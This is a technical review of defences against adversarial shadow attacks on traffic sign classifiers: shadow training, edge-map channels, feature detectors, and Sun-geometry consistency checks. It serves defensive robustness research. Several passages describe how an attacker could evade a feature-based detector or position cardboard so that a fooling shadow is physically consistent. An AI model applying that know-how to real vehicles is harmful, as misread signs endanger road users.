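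## Retraining the classifier to depend less on shading

If a classifier reads a shaded sign correctly, no alarm is needed, whether a branch or a piece of cardboard cast the shadow. This is the best argument for not trying to tell the two apart. Retraining aims to shrink F, the set of shadows that make the classifier fail. If F were empty, no shadow, adversarial or ordinary, would cause a misreading. The retrained classifier would also use the original image, avoiding the damage that correction can do to a numeral.

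Retraining the classifier to depend less on shading is a reasonable aim because a shadow leaves most of the information on a sign in place. If white paint reflects 20 times as much light as black numerals in full sun, it still does when both are in the shade, and people read shaded signs without trouble.

### Training on shaded signs

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce its average error on the training images. *Adversarial training* reduces the error on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce. For shadows, the goal is to choose θ to minimise

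average over training images of [ max over shadows S of loss(θ, image shaded by S, true sign) ]

where the loss is high when the network gives the true sign a low confidence.

Finding the worst shadow for each image would mean running the attack on every training image in every pass through the data. GTSRB has about 39,000 training images, and a successful search took 127 queries on average, so one pass would need roughly five million. Zhong and colleagues considered this too slow, so they instead gave each image one shadow per pass, with random corners and a random k. The table shows the effect at k = 0.43. Robustness is the share of signs on which the attack fails.

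| Network | Clean accuracy | Robustness | Queries per successful attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LISA, ordinary training | 99.63% | 1.73% | 91 |
| LISA, random shadows | 99.56% | 40.93% | 850 |
| GTSRB, ordinary training | 99.00% | 9.53% | 127 |
| GTSRB, random shadows | 98.91% | 25.57% | 465 |

The method costs almost no clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeds on about three in four German signs.

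Retraining on random shadows may protect the classifier from tree shadows better than these figures suggest. Suppose 1% of possible triangular shadows mislead the classifier on a certain sign, and retraining makes nine tenths of them harmless. Random triangles would then cause a tenth as many misreadings, but a search could still find one of the remaining 0.1%, and the sign would still count as a success for the attacker. The higher query counts are consistent with this, since they suggest that harmful triangles became harder to find. Counting the errors under random shadows before and after retraining would test this explanation.

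### Adding an edge map or a threshold map

Wang and colleagues added a fourth channel to the classifier's input, alongside red, green and blue. It contains either a threshold map or an edge map, which depends less on brightness than the colour channels do. Only the first layer of the network had to change. People recognise signs largely by the outlines of the border and the symbol, but the researchers' maps of influential pixels suggested that standard sign classifiers don't necessarily rely on those outlines.

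The threshold map compares each pixel's value s with a weighted average T of the 3-by-3 block around it:

b(i, j) = 255 if s(i, j) > T(i, j), and 0 otherwise

T(i, j) = Σ G(x, y) × s(x, y)

The weights G add up to 1 and are largest at the centre. If a shadow multiplies all nine values by the same factor, it multiplies s and T by that factor too, so the comparison gives the same result.

One example is the border between white paint and a black numeral, with column weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ for the local average. In the sun, a white pixel beside the numeral has a value of 231, above its local average of 187, so it becomes 255 in the map. In the shade, its value is 94 and its average is 75, so it again becomes 255. The numeral's edge pixel is below its local average in both cases (56 against 100 in the sun, 17 against 36 in the shade), so it becomes 0.

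The map still contains the outlines of shadows, however. Where lit white paint meets shaded white paint, the lit pixels are brighter than their local average and the shaded pixels are darker, which produces a line that the network has to learn to ignore. In the middle of an evenly painted area, a pixel and its local average are almost equal, so camera noise largely determines which is brighter.

The edge map comes from the Canny algorithm, which works in four steps:

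1. Blur the image slightly to reduce noise.
2. Measure how steeply brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction.
3. Keep only pixels where the change is steeper than at the two neighbours along that direction.
4. Accept pixels above a high threshold, reject those below a low one, and accept those in between only if they connect to an accepted edge.

Wang and colleagues set the two thresholds from the image's median value, μ:

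low = max(0, μ × (1 − σ)), high = min(255, μ × (1 + σ)), with σ = 0.33

The researchers used the median because shadows pull the mean down. But the same two thresholds apply to the whole image, while the difference in brightness between the white and the numeral falls from 175 levels in the sun to 77 in the shade. A faint edge can therefore disappear inside a dark shadow, so they expected threshold maps to do better than edge maps under dark shadows.

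The training data came in four versions: with and without random shadows, each with and without shearing, rotation and shifting. The table gives robustness on GTSRB.

| k | No defence | Random shadows | Threshold map | Edge map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 2.63% | 15.89% | 73.82% | 75.41% |
| 0.43 | 9.53% | 28.38% | 76.63% | 78.02% |
| 0.50 | 12.85% | 30.26% | 76.71% | 79.33% |
| 0.70 | 33.27% | 55.30% | 78.57% | 85.46% |

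Edge maps did better at every k, but their lead shrank from about seven points under the weakest shadows to less than two under the darkest. Wang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 98%, about one point below the original network. Their score for random shadows at k = 0.43 is slightly higher than the 25.57% in the original study because they repeated the training.

The improvement is large, and hidden gradients can't explain it. Threshold and Canny maps block attacks that follow the network's gradients, but the shadow search uses only the network's scores. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the fourth channel, because the new networks also trained on sheared, rotated and shifted signs, and the published tables don't separate the effects of the two changes.

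Wang and colleagues also report that attacks on their networks need more queries, 355 with threshold maps and 456 with edge maps, compared with 126 after random-shadow training. The 126 appears to be mislabelled, because it and nearly all the other values in that row match those that Zhong and colleagues gave for the *undefended* network. Attacks on Zhong and colleagues' network retrained with random shadows needed 465 queries, so the fourth channel reduced the number of successful attacks without making those attacks slower to find.

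An attacker could still fool the classifier on about 22% of signs with an average shadow. Wang and colleagues call this robustness insufficient for critical tasks such as sign recognition and describe the work as a starting point.

### A bound that does not hold

Most research on robustness concerns attacks that change every pixel by at most some amount ε. Wang and colleagues tried to bring shadows into this framework with a theorem. It says that a shadow with coefficient k changes no RGB value by more than

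ε = ‖M‖ × 100 × (1 − k)

where M is the matrix that converts CIELAB to RGB, and ‖M‖ is the most by which it can enlarge a change. The first half of the proof is sound. Lightness never exceeds 100, so a shadow lowers it by at most 100 × (1 − k), or 57 units at k = 0.43.

The second half fails because no such matrix exists. The conversion cubes a function of lightness, applies a matrix, and compresses the result for storage. If the conversion were linear, changing lightness by one unit would change RGB values by the same number of levels on every surface. The table shows this test for k = 0.43, using the standard sRGB conversion.

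| Paint | Lightness | RGB value | RGB levels lost per unit of lightness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 100 → 43 | 255 → 102 | 2.7 |
| Pale grey | 80 → 34 | 198 → 81 | 2.6 |
| Middle grey | 50 → 22 | 119 → 52 | 2.4 |
| Dark grey | 20 → 9 | 48 → 25 | 2.1 |
| Sign red (red channel) | 45 → 19 | 201 → 122 | 3.1 |

Lowering L for the red paint while keeping a and b fixed also gives negative green and blue values, which software has to set to zero.

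Replacing ‖M‖ with the steepest slope of the real conversion would repair the theorem, but the result would still be of little use. At k = 0.43, white paint loses about 153 levels, or 60% of the full range. An attacker who could change every pixel by that much could turn any sign into a plain grey square, so no classifier could withstand all such changes. Wang and colleagues remark that an attack using the ε from their formula "completely destroys the image", and they tested a far smaller value of 0.007 instead. They claimed a certifiable defence against shadows in an earlier version of the paper but dropped the claim in the workshop version.

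Testing every possible shadow could provide a guarantee instead. If the corners lie on whole pixels of a 32-by-32 image, there are about 178 million triangles to try on each sign at one value of k. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, measured about 0.01 milliseconds per image for the standard GTSRB network. At that speed, the test would take half an hour per sign, not counting the time to draw the shadows. The guarantee would not cover other shapes or real shadows with soft edges.

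### Larger networks and vision-language models

The networks in these studies are easy to fool. Pavlitska and colleagues attacked eight networks with sticker-like patterns on stop signs and "speed limit 30" signs. The small LISA network was the most vulnerable, and general-purpose networks were much less so. One of them, ResNet18, was also slightly more accurate on clean LISA signs (99.85% against 99.71%). Pavlitska and colleagues did not test shadows, but their results suggest that an engineer should try a better network before adding a special defence to a weak one.

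A newer network design doesn't by itself protect a classifier from shadow attacks. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, tested two newer networks on shaded GTSRB signs. YOLOv5-cls fell from 95% accuracy on clean signs to 56% on attacked ones, and ViT-small fell from 96% to 23%. Adversarial training raised their accuracy on attacked signs to 69% and 60%, but lowered it on clean signs to 74% and 68%. This training didn't include shadow attacks, which the networks faced only in testing.

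Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, did much better. After fine-tuning on traffic signs, NVILA-8B correctly classified about 98% of attacked signs and Qwen-VL about 83%, and both exceeded 95% on clean signs. Without fine-tuning, the six models in the study classified between 1% and 31% of signs correctly. These models have billions of parameters, so running them in a car for every sign in every frame takes a lot of computation.

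### LAMDA

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* tries to pass some of this robustness on to ordinary classifiers. Its method, LAMDA, uses language only during training. NVILA first describes each type of sign in a sentence, such as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A text encoder then turns these descriptions, and separately the names of the signs, into fixed lists of numbers called prototypes. The classifier trains on clean images with three losses:

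total loss = classification loss + λ × alignment loss + μ × prototype loss

The alignment loss pulls the image's features towards the description of the correct sign and away from the others. The prototype loss gives partial credit to signs with similar names, so "speed limit 30" scores higher than "no entry" when the true answer is "speed limit 50". Results were best with λ = μ = 1. After training, the engineer discards the text and keeps a standard classifier that runs as fast as before.

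The table shows accuracy before and after LAMDA for four networks. "Light" means bright areas like those from sunlight or headlights, and "patch" means printed stickers.

| Image set and network | Clean | Light | Shadow | Patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 96.0 → 100.0% | 75.8 → 79.4% | 61.4 → 73.9% | 50.4 → 54.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 96.1 → 100.0% | 73.8 → 76.1% | 56.7 → 65.9% | 55.3 → 60.4% |
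| GTSRB, Swin-T | 99.5 → 100.0% | 75.6 → 76.6% | 71.1 → 74.4% | 66.9 → 69.1% |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 99.0 → 100.0% | 71.1 → 75.4% | 68.1 → 76.3% | 58.9 → 60.8% |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 99.3 → 99.1% | 48.4 → 50.9% | 61.6 → 66.3% | 51.5 → 55.1% |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 98.6 → 99.4% | 42.3 → 55.5% | 58.4 → 64.8% | 56.8 → 64.6% |
| LISA, Swin-T | 98.7 → 99.6% | 40.8 → 52.1% | 60.5 → 65.1% | 53.0 → 55.1% |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 98.9 → 99.8% | 43.3 → 44.7% | 60.2 → 70.3% | 43.6 → 46.5% |

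LAMDA was the only one of the ten defences in the study to improve accuracy under attack in all 24 cases. Some of the others did better against a single attack. JPEG compression, for example, raised ResNet-18's accuracy on GTSRB by 8.7 points against patches, twice LAMDA's gain, but lowered it by 11.8 points under shadows. The content of the descriptions also seems to matter. Irrelevant text lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on shaded GTSRB signs by 6.4 points, whereas the real descriptions raised it by 12.5.

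These scores aren't comparable with the 78% for edge maps, because the attacked images came from searches against the two old standard networks, not the networks under test. Wang and colleagues let the attacker search against the defended classifier, which is a much harder test. The LAMDA study leaves attacks of that kind to future work, omits adversarial training, and does not compare LAMDA with the fourth-channel defence. The study's only physical test used stickers, and LAMDA raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16.

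Some of the figures also need checking. All four networks reach a remarkably high 99.99% on clean GTSRB images. The ordinary ResNet-18 scores only 96.0%, while Pavlitska and colleagues got 99.2% from the same design with ordinary training, so a weak starting point may account for part of LAMDA's gain. The comparison with other defences has a more serious problem. Eight of the changes listed for shaded signs match, to two decimal places, changes that MohajerAnsari and colleagues reported for different networks. Dropout, for instance, lowers the score by 8.26 points for ResNet-18 in one paper and for YOLOv5-cls in the other. Coincidence is very unlikely, so at least one of the tables probably contains copied or mislabelled numbers.

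### Side effects

Retraining affects every sign, not just the shaded ones, so even a small loss of clean accuracy matters. As with image correction, if 20% of signs are in shade, each point of accuracy lost on unshaded signs must be offset by a gain of four points on shaded ones. Random-shadow training on GTSRB lowered clean accuracy by 0.09 points, so it must reduce misreadings of ordinary shaded signs by 0.36 points to make up for the loss. The fourth channel lowered clean accuracy by about one point and needs a reduction of four, which may be more than ordinary shadows cause. The adversarial training of YOLOv5-cls lowered it by 21 points and would need a reduction of 84.

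Average accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of error. LAMDA's prototype loss trains a network to treat speed limits as similar, which might replace absurd mistakes with plausible ones, such as reading 30 as 80. A car is more likely to act on a plausible mistake. The study reports only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

A classifier that relies more on edges may become more sensitive to anything that adds or covers edges. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) digitally placed maple, oak and poplar leaves on five US signs, trying many positions, sizes and angles. The LISA network misclassified 10 of the 15 sign-leaf combinations. It classified the "merge" sign as "pedestrian crossing" with about 97% confidence for all three leaves, but it never misclassified the "yield" sign.

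Etim also ran the Canny edge detector on the images. Total edge length grew in all 15, by between 14% and 71%. The average growth was 37% in successful attacks and 34% in failed ones, so the amount of extra edge does not explain which leaves worked. The average brightness of the edge pixels changed by 7.5% in successful attacks and 3.7% in failed ones, but all the failures came from two signs, so the difference may reflect the signs.

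Etim did not test a classifier with a fourth channel for edges. Such a classifier could do worse than an ordinary one on dirty or partly covered signs, because a patch of dirt or a leaf hides part of the symbol's outline and adds its own. A shadow also adds a line, but it leaves the symbol's edges in place. An engineer who adds the edge channel should therefore test it on dirty and partly covered signs as well as shaded ones.

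Training a classifier against one kind of change often doesn't protect it against others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting a classifier can gain robustness to one type of change only by losing some robustness to another. When they trained networks against three types of pixel change at once on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the networks classified only about half of the attacked images correctly. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic distortions sometimes made a network less robust to other changes.

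Shadow training gave mixed results in this respect. On GTSRB, random shadows raised robustness to a simple attack with tiny pixel changes from 37% to 85%, and edge maps raised it to 91%. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, no version exceeded 23%. (The table in the paper by Wang and colleagues labels these numbers as attack success rates, but their discussion treats them as robustness.)

Even among shadows, retraining may protect only against the kind used in training. Both shadow-trained defences learned from polygons with sharp edges and a single k throughout, and the researchers tested them on shadows of the same kind. A network could learn to ignore straight, sharp edges and still fail under the blurred, patchy shade of a tree.

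Training on lighting changes learned from photographs might make a classifier depend less on shading. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network that learned to turn dark GTSRB photographs into bright ones, or the reverse, and then supplied realistic training images. Classifiers trained without it were about 50% accurate on this task, and those trained with it did 10 to 20% better. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) applied the idea to the CURE-TSR signs, learning from mild disturbances and testing on more severe ones. A version for shadows would need photographs of signs in and out of real shade.

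Finally, retraining changes which shadows are harmful. The new F may be smaller, but it can include shadows that the old classifier handled correctly. If a road authority had listed the places where tree shadows mislead a certain car, it would have to check them again after each software update.

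## Using model features, light direction and scene geometry

Even the best retrained classifiers misread some shaded signs, so a check is worth adding if it can use more than pixel values. The table lists four representations that researchers have proposed instead of raw brightness, colour or edges.

| Representation | What it records | Evidence of harm | Evidence of intent | Tests so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
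| Classifier features | The numbers inside a network just before it answers | Yes, but imperfect | None | Small pixel changes |
| Language-guided masks | Which pixels fit a description of a shadow | None | None | Ordinary shadows |
| Opacity maps | How strongly each pixel is shaded | None | A rough distance to the occluder | Ordinary shadows |
| Light and geometry | Where the light comes from and which way surfaces face | None | Only if the shadow is physically impossible | Ordinary shadows and edited photographs |

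No published study appears to have tested any of the four on shadows that someone chose to fool a classifier.

### Features from inside the classifier

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations or features, and the last layer turns its input into a score for every type of sign. A feature-based detector checks whether an image's features are unusual for the type of sign that the classifier predicts.

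A detector that uses the classifier's features can respond directly to the classifier's failure, which a pixel-level check cannot do. The classifier computes its answer from those features, so they must change when the answer does.

*GraphRectify* (2026), a study of moving detectors from one network to another, describes two ways to measure how unusual the features are. One estimates how densely the training images cluster around them. The other is the Mahalanobis distance,

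distance = √[ (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m) ]

where z is the image's list of features, m is the average list for training images of the reported sign, and S describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula counts how many standard deviations each one lies from its average, squares these numbers, adds them and takes the square root.

Suppose a classifier has two features. For genuine "speed limit 35" signs, the first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2. A shaded "speed limit 25" sign that the classifier labels 35 has values of 7 and 8. It lies three standard deviations from the first average and two from the second, so its combined distance is √(9 + 4), or about 3.6. If the features follow bell curves, only about one genuine "speed limit 35" sign in 670 lies that far out,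 which is a reason to doubt the label.

The method can miss harmful shadows and flag harmless ones. A harmful shadow may move the features into the middle of the "speed limit 35" cluster, where they look normal. Zhong and colleagues' attack program makes this more likely because it runs a second search to strengthen the error it has found. A harmless shadow may produce unusual features if the training set contained few shaded signs, and the detector would then flag a sign that the classifier had read correctly.

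Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, apply the idea to robots that label every pixel of a scene. They review detectors that use the density of nearby training images, the network's uncertainty, or differences between its outputs for slightly altered copies of an image. For their own detector, they take ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, general-purpose networks already trained on everyday photographs, and retrain only the last layer to separate clean images from attacked ones.

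Their main results measure how much attacks damage segmentation. They used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. Overlap between the predicted and correct regions fell from 1.00 without an attack to 0.48 at a strength of 0.02, and to 0.10 at a strength of 0.10. These results show that the segmentation network needs protection, but they are not evidence that the detector protects it.

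The evidence for the detector is weak. In the first ten rounds of training, its accuracy on validation images was always 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, the values a set of only three images would give. Sharawy and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 outperforms ResNet-18, but over those ten rounds ResNet-18 averaged 0.79 and ResNet-50 only 0.66. They report no false alarm rate or tests on shadows.

A detector uses information from the classifier only if it reads features from the network that drives the car's decisions. The frozen ResNets appear to be separate from the segmentation network under attack, so they could miss a failure specific to that network. To detect misread signs, an engineer would have to attach the detector to the sign classifier and refit the detector after every software update, since retraining changes the features.

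Attackers can also adapt to feature-based detectors. *GraphRectify* notes that attacks that account for the detector have often bypassed detectors that previously looked reliable. A shadow search could do this by adding the detector's score to its objective, to favor triangles that fool the classifier and that the detector scores as normal. A triangle has only six coordinates, so the search may not always find one that does both. The most useful test of such a detector would measure how often the search succeeds, but nobody seems to have done this.

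Attention maps are another internal signal a detector could use, but attackers already target them, as in the attention-guided search that produced shadows for a whole approach to a sign. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, cites two other attacks on sign classifiers that use attention.

Even a perfect feature-based detector would reveal only harm, because identical pixels produce identical features in every layer.

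### Adding language to a shadow detector

Shadow detectors tend to mistake dark paint for shadow. SVL, the detector from Wang and colleagues' *Revisiting Shadow Detection from a Vision-Language Perspective*, uses text to reduce this error, whereas LAMDA uses text to train the sign classifier.

SVL starts with two networks that have already been trained, one for images and one for text. The text network turns phrases about shadows into a list of numbers. The image network produces a list for each small patch of the photograph and another for the photograph as a whole. SVL then works in three steps:

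1. Compare the list for the whole photograph with the text, and learn to predict from this comparison what share of the scene is in shadow.
2. Compare each patch with both the text and the whole photograph.
3. Combine these comparisons with fine detail from an early layer to draw the mask.

Training changes less than 1% of the system's parameters. On the SBU photographs, SVL's balanced error rate was 2.43%, compared with 2.74% for the best earlier detector in the study. On ISTD, where shadows have cleaner edges, an earlier detector did slightly better, with 0.86% against SVL's 0.91%.

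The test on difficult images is more relevant to traffic signs. Wang and colleagues selected the 20% of photographs with the most dark but unshaded surface, then scored the detectors on the darkest 20% of pixels in each. SVL had a balanced error rate of 7.22%, compared with 10.00% for the next best detector. But in the difficult photographs from UCF, a dataset SVL was not trained on, only 47.5% of the dark pixels it marked as shadow were in shadow. A mask with that many errors could still lead a shadow remover to fade a sign's black numerals.

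It is less clear how much the meaning of the words contributes. The table gives balanced error rates on SBU for different texts.

| Text given to the detector | Balanced error rate |
| --- | --- |
| No text branch | 3.65% |
| Descriptions of dark regions | 3.11% |
| A learned list of numbers instead of words | 3.04% |
| Irrelevant text | 2.75% |
| Descriptions of shadows | 2.43% |

Irrelevant text achieved about three quarters of the improvement, so much of the gain seems to come from the extra comparisons and training objectives that accompany the text. The right words help further, but describing shadows merely as dark regions works worse than describing something unrelated.

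SVL still outputs a shadow mask. The mask could improve a check's estimate of k or help a shadow remover locate the shadow more accurately, but it doesn't show what cast the shadow or whether the classifier has mislabeled the sign.

### Opacity instead of a yes-or-no mask

A yes-or-no mask treats a pixel at the faint edge of a shadow like one in its dark centre. *Under the Shadow* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the mask with an opacity map, which gives each pixel a value from 0 for no shadow to 1 for the strongest. If opacity means the share of light lost, a shadow that leaves 14% of the light has an opacity of 0.86, and a point halfway across its penumbra has an opacity of 0.43.

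To train the network, Qiao and colleagues lighten or darken the shadow in copies of a photograph. The network compares two versions of one scene and learns to separate the shadow's position, which stays the same, from its opacity, which changes. It then combines the two into a map. The researchers also collected 2,653 scenes with varied objects and light sources. When they scored the method as an ordinary shadow detector, its balanced error rate was 1.32%, compared with 1.55% for the 2021 detector that separated brightness from other features.

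The clearest benefit is for shadow removal. Qiao and colleagues report that replacing the 2021 detector's mask with their opacity map raised PSNR from 37.31 dB to 42.06 dB, reducing the typical error from about 3.5 brightness levels to 2. The ground-truth mask, presumably a yes-or-no one, scored only 37.78 dB. A graded map can show how much to brighten each part of the penumbra, which should reduce the bright and dark lines that a hard mask leaves across a sign.

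An opacity map could also help to estimate the occluder's distance, because it records the penumbra's width. In a small crop, however, the estimate could easily be wrong by a metre or more. A good estimate would narrow the search for the object but would not show why it was there. Qiao and colleagues worked only with ordinary shadows.

### Predicting where a shadow should fall

The Sun is so far away that its rays reach a street almost parallel. Its height and direction therefore determine where every shadow in the scene falls. For a vertical pole on level ground,

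shadow length = pole height / tan(height of the Sun in degrees)

With the Sun 35° above the horizon in the south-west, a 3 m pole casts a shadow about 4.3 m long towards the north-east. If a photograph taken at that moment shows the pole's shadow pointing south-east, someone has altered the picture or the shadow comes from another light source.

A traffic sign is vertical, so the calculation needs one more angle. Let a be the Sun's height, b the horizontal angle between the Sun and the direction the sign faces, and d the distance of an object in front of the sign's face. The object's shadow lands on the sign at a point that is shifted from the object by

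sideways shift = d × tan(b)

downward shift = d × tan(a) / cos(b)

Suppose the sign faces south and the Sun is 40° high and 30° west of south. The tip of a branch 2 m in front of the sign casts its shadow 1.15 m further east and 1.94 m lower. An engineer can also start at a shaded spot on the sign and follow a line towards the Sun. For each metre away from the sign's face, the line rises 0.97 m and moves 0.58 m west. Whatever shades that spot must lie on this line.

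A car can calculate the Sun's position from the time and its location, so it doesn't have to estimate it from the image. It would also need to know which way the sign faces, from a map or from the shape of the sign in the image. Photo verification has used the same link between time, location and the Sun's position. *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (2018) cites earlier work that estimated the Sun's compass direction to check when a geotagged photograph was taken.

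Hu and colleagues' method estimates the light direction and the surfaces from a single photograph. It uses an existing network to estimate depth, then uses the depth to estimate the direction each surface faces. One part of the system finds cast and attached shadows, and another uses them to estimate where the light comes from. The system then maps the surfaces that face away from that light and uses this map to find the shadows again. It repeats the cycle three times, which takes 0.55 seconds per image instead of 0.18.

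The geometry helped mainly with attached shadows. The balanced error rate for these was 12.93%, compared with 19.49% for the best older detector after retraining on the same images. For cast shadows, the kind that matters on a sign, the rate was 5.04%, slightly worse than the best retrained detector's 4.52%. The method assumes a single distant light, so it may not work well at night or under several lamps. It can fail when the estimated surface directions are wrong, and it doesn't link a cast shadow to the object that made it.

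The same geometry gives a simple test for flat signs. When the Sun is behind a sign, no direct sunlight reaches its face, so no object can cast a shadow there by blocking it. This happens late in the afternoon for a sign that faces east. A sharp dark triangle on the face at that time must have another cause, such as a lamp, a dark sticker, an edited image or sunlight reflected off a window. Nobody appears to have tried this test on traffic signs.

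Image forensics, the study of whether photographs are genuine, has used similar reasoning for years. In a photograph with one light source, lines joining points on shadows to the matching points on the objects that cast them should meet at a single point or run parallel. *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (2024) describes a geometric method that checks whether the shadows in an image are consistent with one main light. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) points out that a shadow added by a forger can look convincing and still fail such a test if it doesn't match the scene's lighting.

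These tests require matching each shadow to the object that casts it. *Instance Shadow Detection with A Single-Stage Detector* (2022) describes a network that finds these pairs and takes the line between the centre of the object and the centre of its shadow as the direction of the light in the picture. In one of its examples, a girl and her shadow are pasted unchanged into another photograph, where they don't match the shadows already there. Finding the pair is often the hard part for a shadow on a traffic sign, because the object that casts it may not be in the picture.

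### Testing vision-language models on misplaced shadows

A vision-language model might judge a shadow without explicit measurements. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Did the Light Come From?* with a benchmark, ShadowBench. They started with 2,715 scenes photographed with and without an object, and kept 458 after automatic and human screening. They compared the two photographs of each scene to isolate the object's shadow as a separate layer.

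They then built versions of each scene with the correct shadow, with no shadow, and with a shadow in the wrong direction. They made the last version by mirroring the object together with its shadow and leaving the background unchanged. This kept the shadow consistent with the object but made both inconsistent with the light in the rest of the scene.

The table compares the average score of the open models (those with public weights) with that of Gemini-3.1-pro, the best model in the study, and with people.

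| Task | Guessing | Open models | Gemini-3.1-pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a visible shadow's direction (left, down or right) | 33.3% | 61.2% | 88.6% | 93.2% |
| Infer the direction after the shadow is removed | 33.3% | 35.6% | 50.8% | 85.7% |
| Pick the correct image from a correct and a mirrored one | 50.0% | 51.4% | 63.0% | 90.9% |

The models could mostly identify a shadow's direction but could not judge whether that direction was correct. Each pair of images was shown twice, with the positions swapped, so a model that always chose the same side would score 50%. Eleven of the 19 open models chose one side at least 90% of the time. The models could detect missing shadows, and the open ones chose the image with a shadow over the one without in about 80% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

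Mirroring also changes the shading on the object, which could have affected the result, so Morita and colleagues ran a control in which only the shadow changed. They rotated each shadow to three wrong directions, which gave 1,374 pairs. On these pairs, the open models chose correctly 64.0% of the time.

This apparent progress probably came from the models responding to traces of the editing. A rotated shadow no longer has a shape the object could cast, and rotation disturbs fine detail along its edge. To reduce these traces, the researchers had an image generator redraw each rotated shadow on a blank background, then placed it back in the photograph. Accuracy fell to 56.3%, and to 52.3% on the 98 pairs in which three people could see no sign of editing.

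| How the researchers made the wrong shadow | Pairs | Open models | Five best open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated | 1,374 | 64.0% | 76.8% |
| Rotated, and about as visible as the correct shadow | 200 | 60.7% | 69.2% |
| Rotated, about as visible, and cleanly edited | 112 | 57.1% | 62.4% |
| Rotated and redrawn | 1,374 | 56.3% | 63.8% |
| Redrawn, and about as visible as the correct shadow | 358 | 54.6% | 58.3% |
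| Redrawn, about as visible, and free of visible traces | 98 | 52.3% | 55.1% |
| Mirrored with the object | 458 | 51.4% | 53.4% |

People still chose correctly 94.4% of the time. The paper's text gives this score for the screened rotations, while a caption seems to apply it to the redrawn pairs. Either way, the pictures contained enough information about the light for a person to decide, but the models did not use it.

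The models improved when Morita and colleagues had each one prompt an image generator to add the missing shadow, then choose the candidate that matched the generator's version. The open models' average rose from 51.4% to 73.5%, and the best of them reached 89.6%. The generator had evidently learned something about how light falls from producing realistic pictures. The researchers used the two proprietary models in June 2026, and newer ones may do better without a generator.

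The drop from 64.0% to 52.3% gives anyone who builds a shadow check a reason to be wary of test images, because adversarial shadows drawn onto photographs of signs may contain similar traces. ShadowBench contains no adversarial shadows, and no classifier misreads anything in it. Its wrong shadows also contain errors that an attacker's shadows need not have.

### When the occluder is outside the picture

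Geometry can predict where an object's shadow should fall only if the object's position is known. An object that shades a sign is between the sign and the Sun, on the camera's side of the sign, and is often above or behind the camera.

The south-facing sign again serves as an example, with the Sun 40° high and 30° west of south. A camera at the same height as the sign looks at it from 15 m straight in front, and its picture reaches 20° above the horizontal. The line from the sign towards the Sun leaves the top of the picture about 4 m in front of the sign, so the camera could see a branch on that line 2 m from the sign but not a tree 10 m from it. From 5 m away, the camera could not see anything on that line more than about 1.4 m from the sign. If a classifier receives only a tight crop around the sign, its input contains almost none of the surroundings at any distance.

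A missing occluder is therefore poor evidence of an attack. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) discusses a picture in which a shadow on a pavement would need a tree in front of it. The picture shows no tree, which is a contradiction because the tree would have to be inside the picture. The shade on a sign rarely allows such a firm conclusion, since an unseen building or tree can usually explain it.

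The shape of a shadow doesn't help much either in telling whether it is adversarial. *Portrait Shadow Manipulation* (Zhang, 2020) separates the shadows that a face casts on itself from "foreign" shadows, cast by objects outside the portrait. The form of the face limits the shapes that the first kind can take, but a foreign shadow can have any shape, depending on the object and the position of the light. A triangular shadow on a sign could come from the corner of a roof, a neighbouring sign or a piece of cardboard.

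Training data make the problem worse. Hsieh (2024) notes in *ADSP Advanced Dataset for Shadow Processing* that most shadow datasets contain few visible occluders. A network trained on them has few examples for learning to link a shadow to the object that cast it, and even fewer for learning to judge whether an unseen object could plausibly have cast it.

A map of the surroundings could help distinguish adversarial shadows from ordinary ones. If the map showed that the sign stood in an open field, the car's software could trace a line from the shaded spot towards the Sun and find nothing tall enough to cast the shadow. That would justify a closer look, although the cause could still be a parked lorry that the map doesn't show.

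### Real cardboard in real sunlight

The main limit of all the light and geometry tests is that a real object in sunlight casts a physically consistent shadow, whatever the reason it is there. If someone holds cardboard 2 m in front of the example sign, the cardboard's shadow falls 1.15 m to the east and 1.94 m lower, just as a branch's would. The shadow's edge is as soft as the distance requires, and it points the same way as the other shadows in the street.

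The attacker can also use the same formulas. The search by Zhong and colleagues finds where the triangle has to fall on the sign. The attacker can then work backwards from the Sun's position to calculate where to put the cardboard, so the resulting shadow is consistent with the physics.

Consistency tests can expose other kinds of attack. According to *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, an attacker can apply a chosen shadow to the real sign or to a digital image of it. A shadow that is pasted into an image or cast by a lamp may not match the Sun's position. A dark sticker that imitates a shadow would stand out when the Sun is behind the sign. At other times it could pass the test, because a single image seldom rules out an unseen object blocking the Sun.

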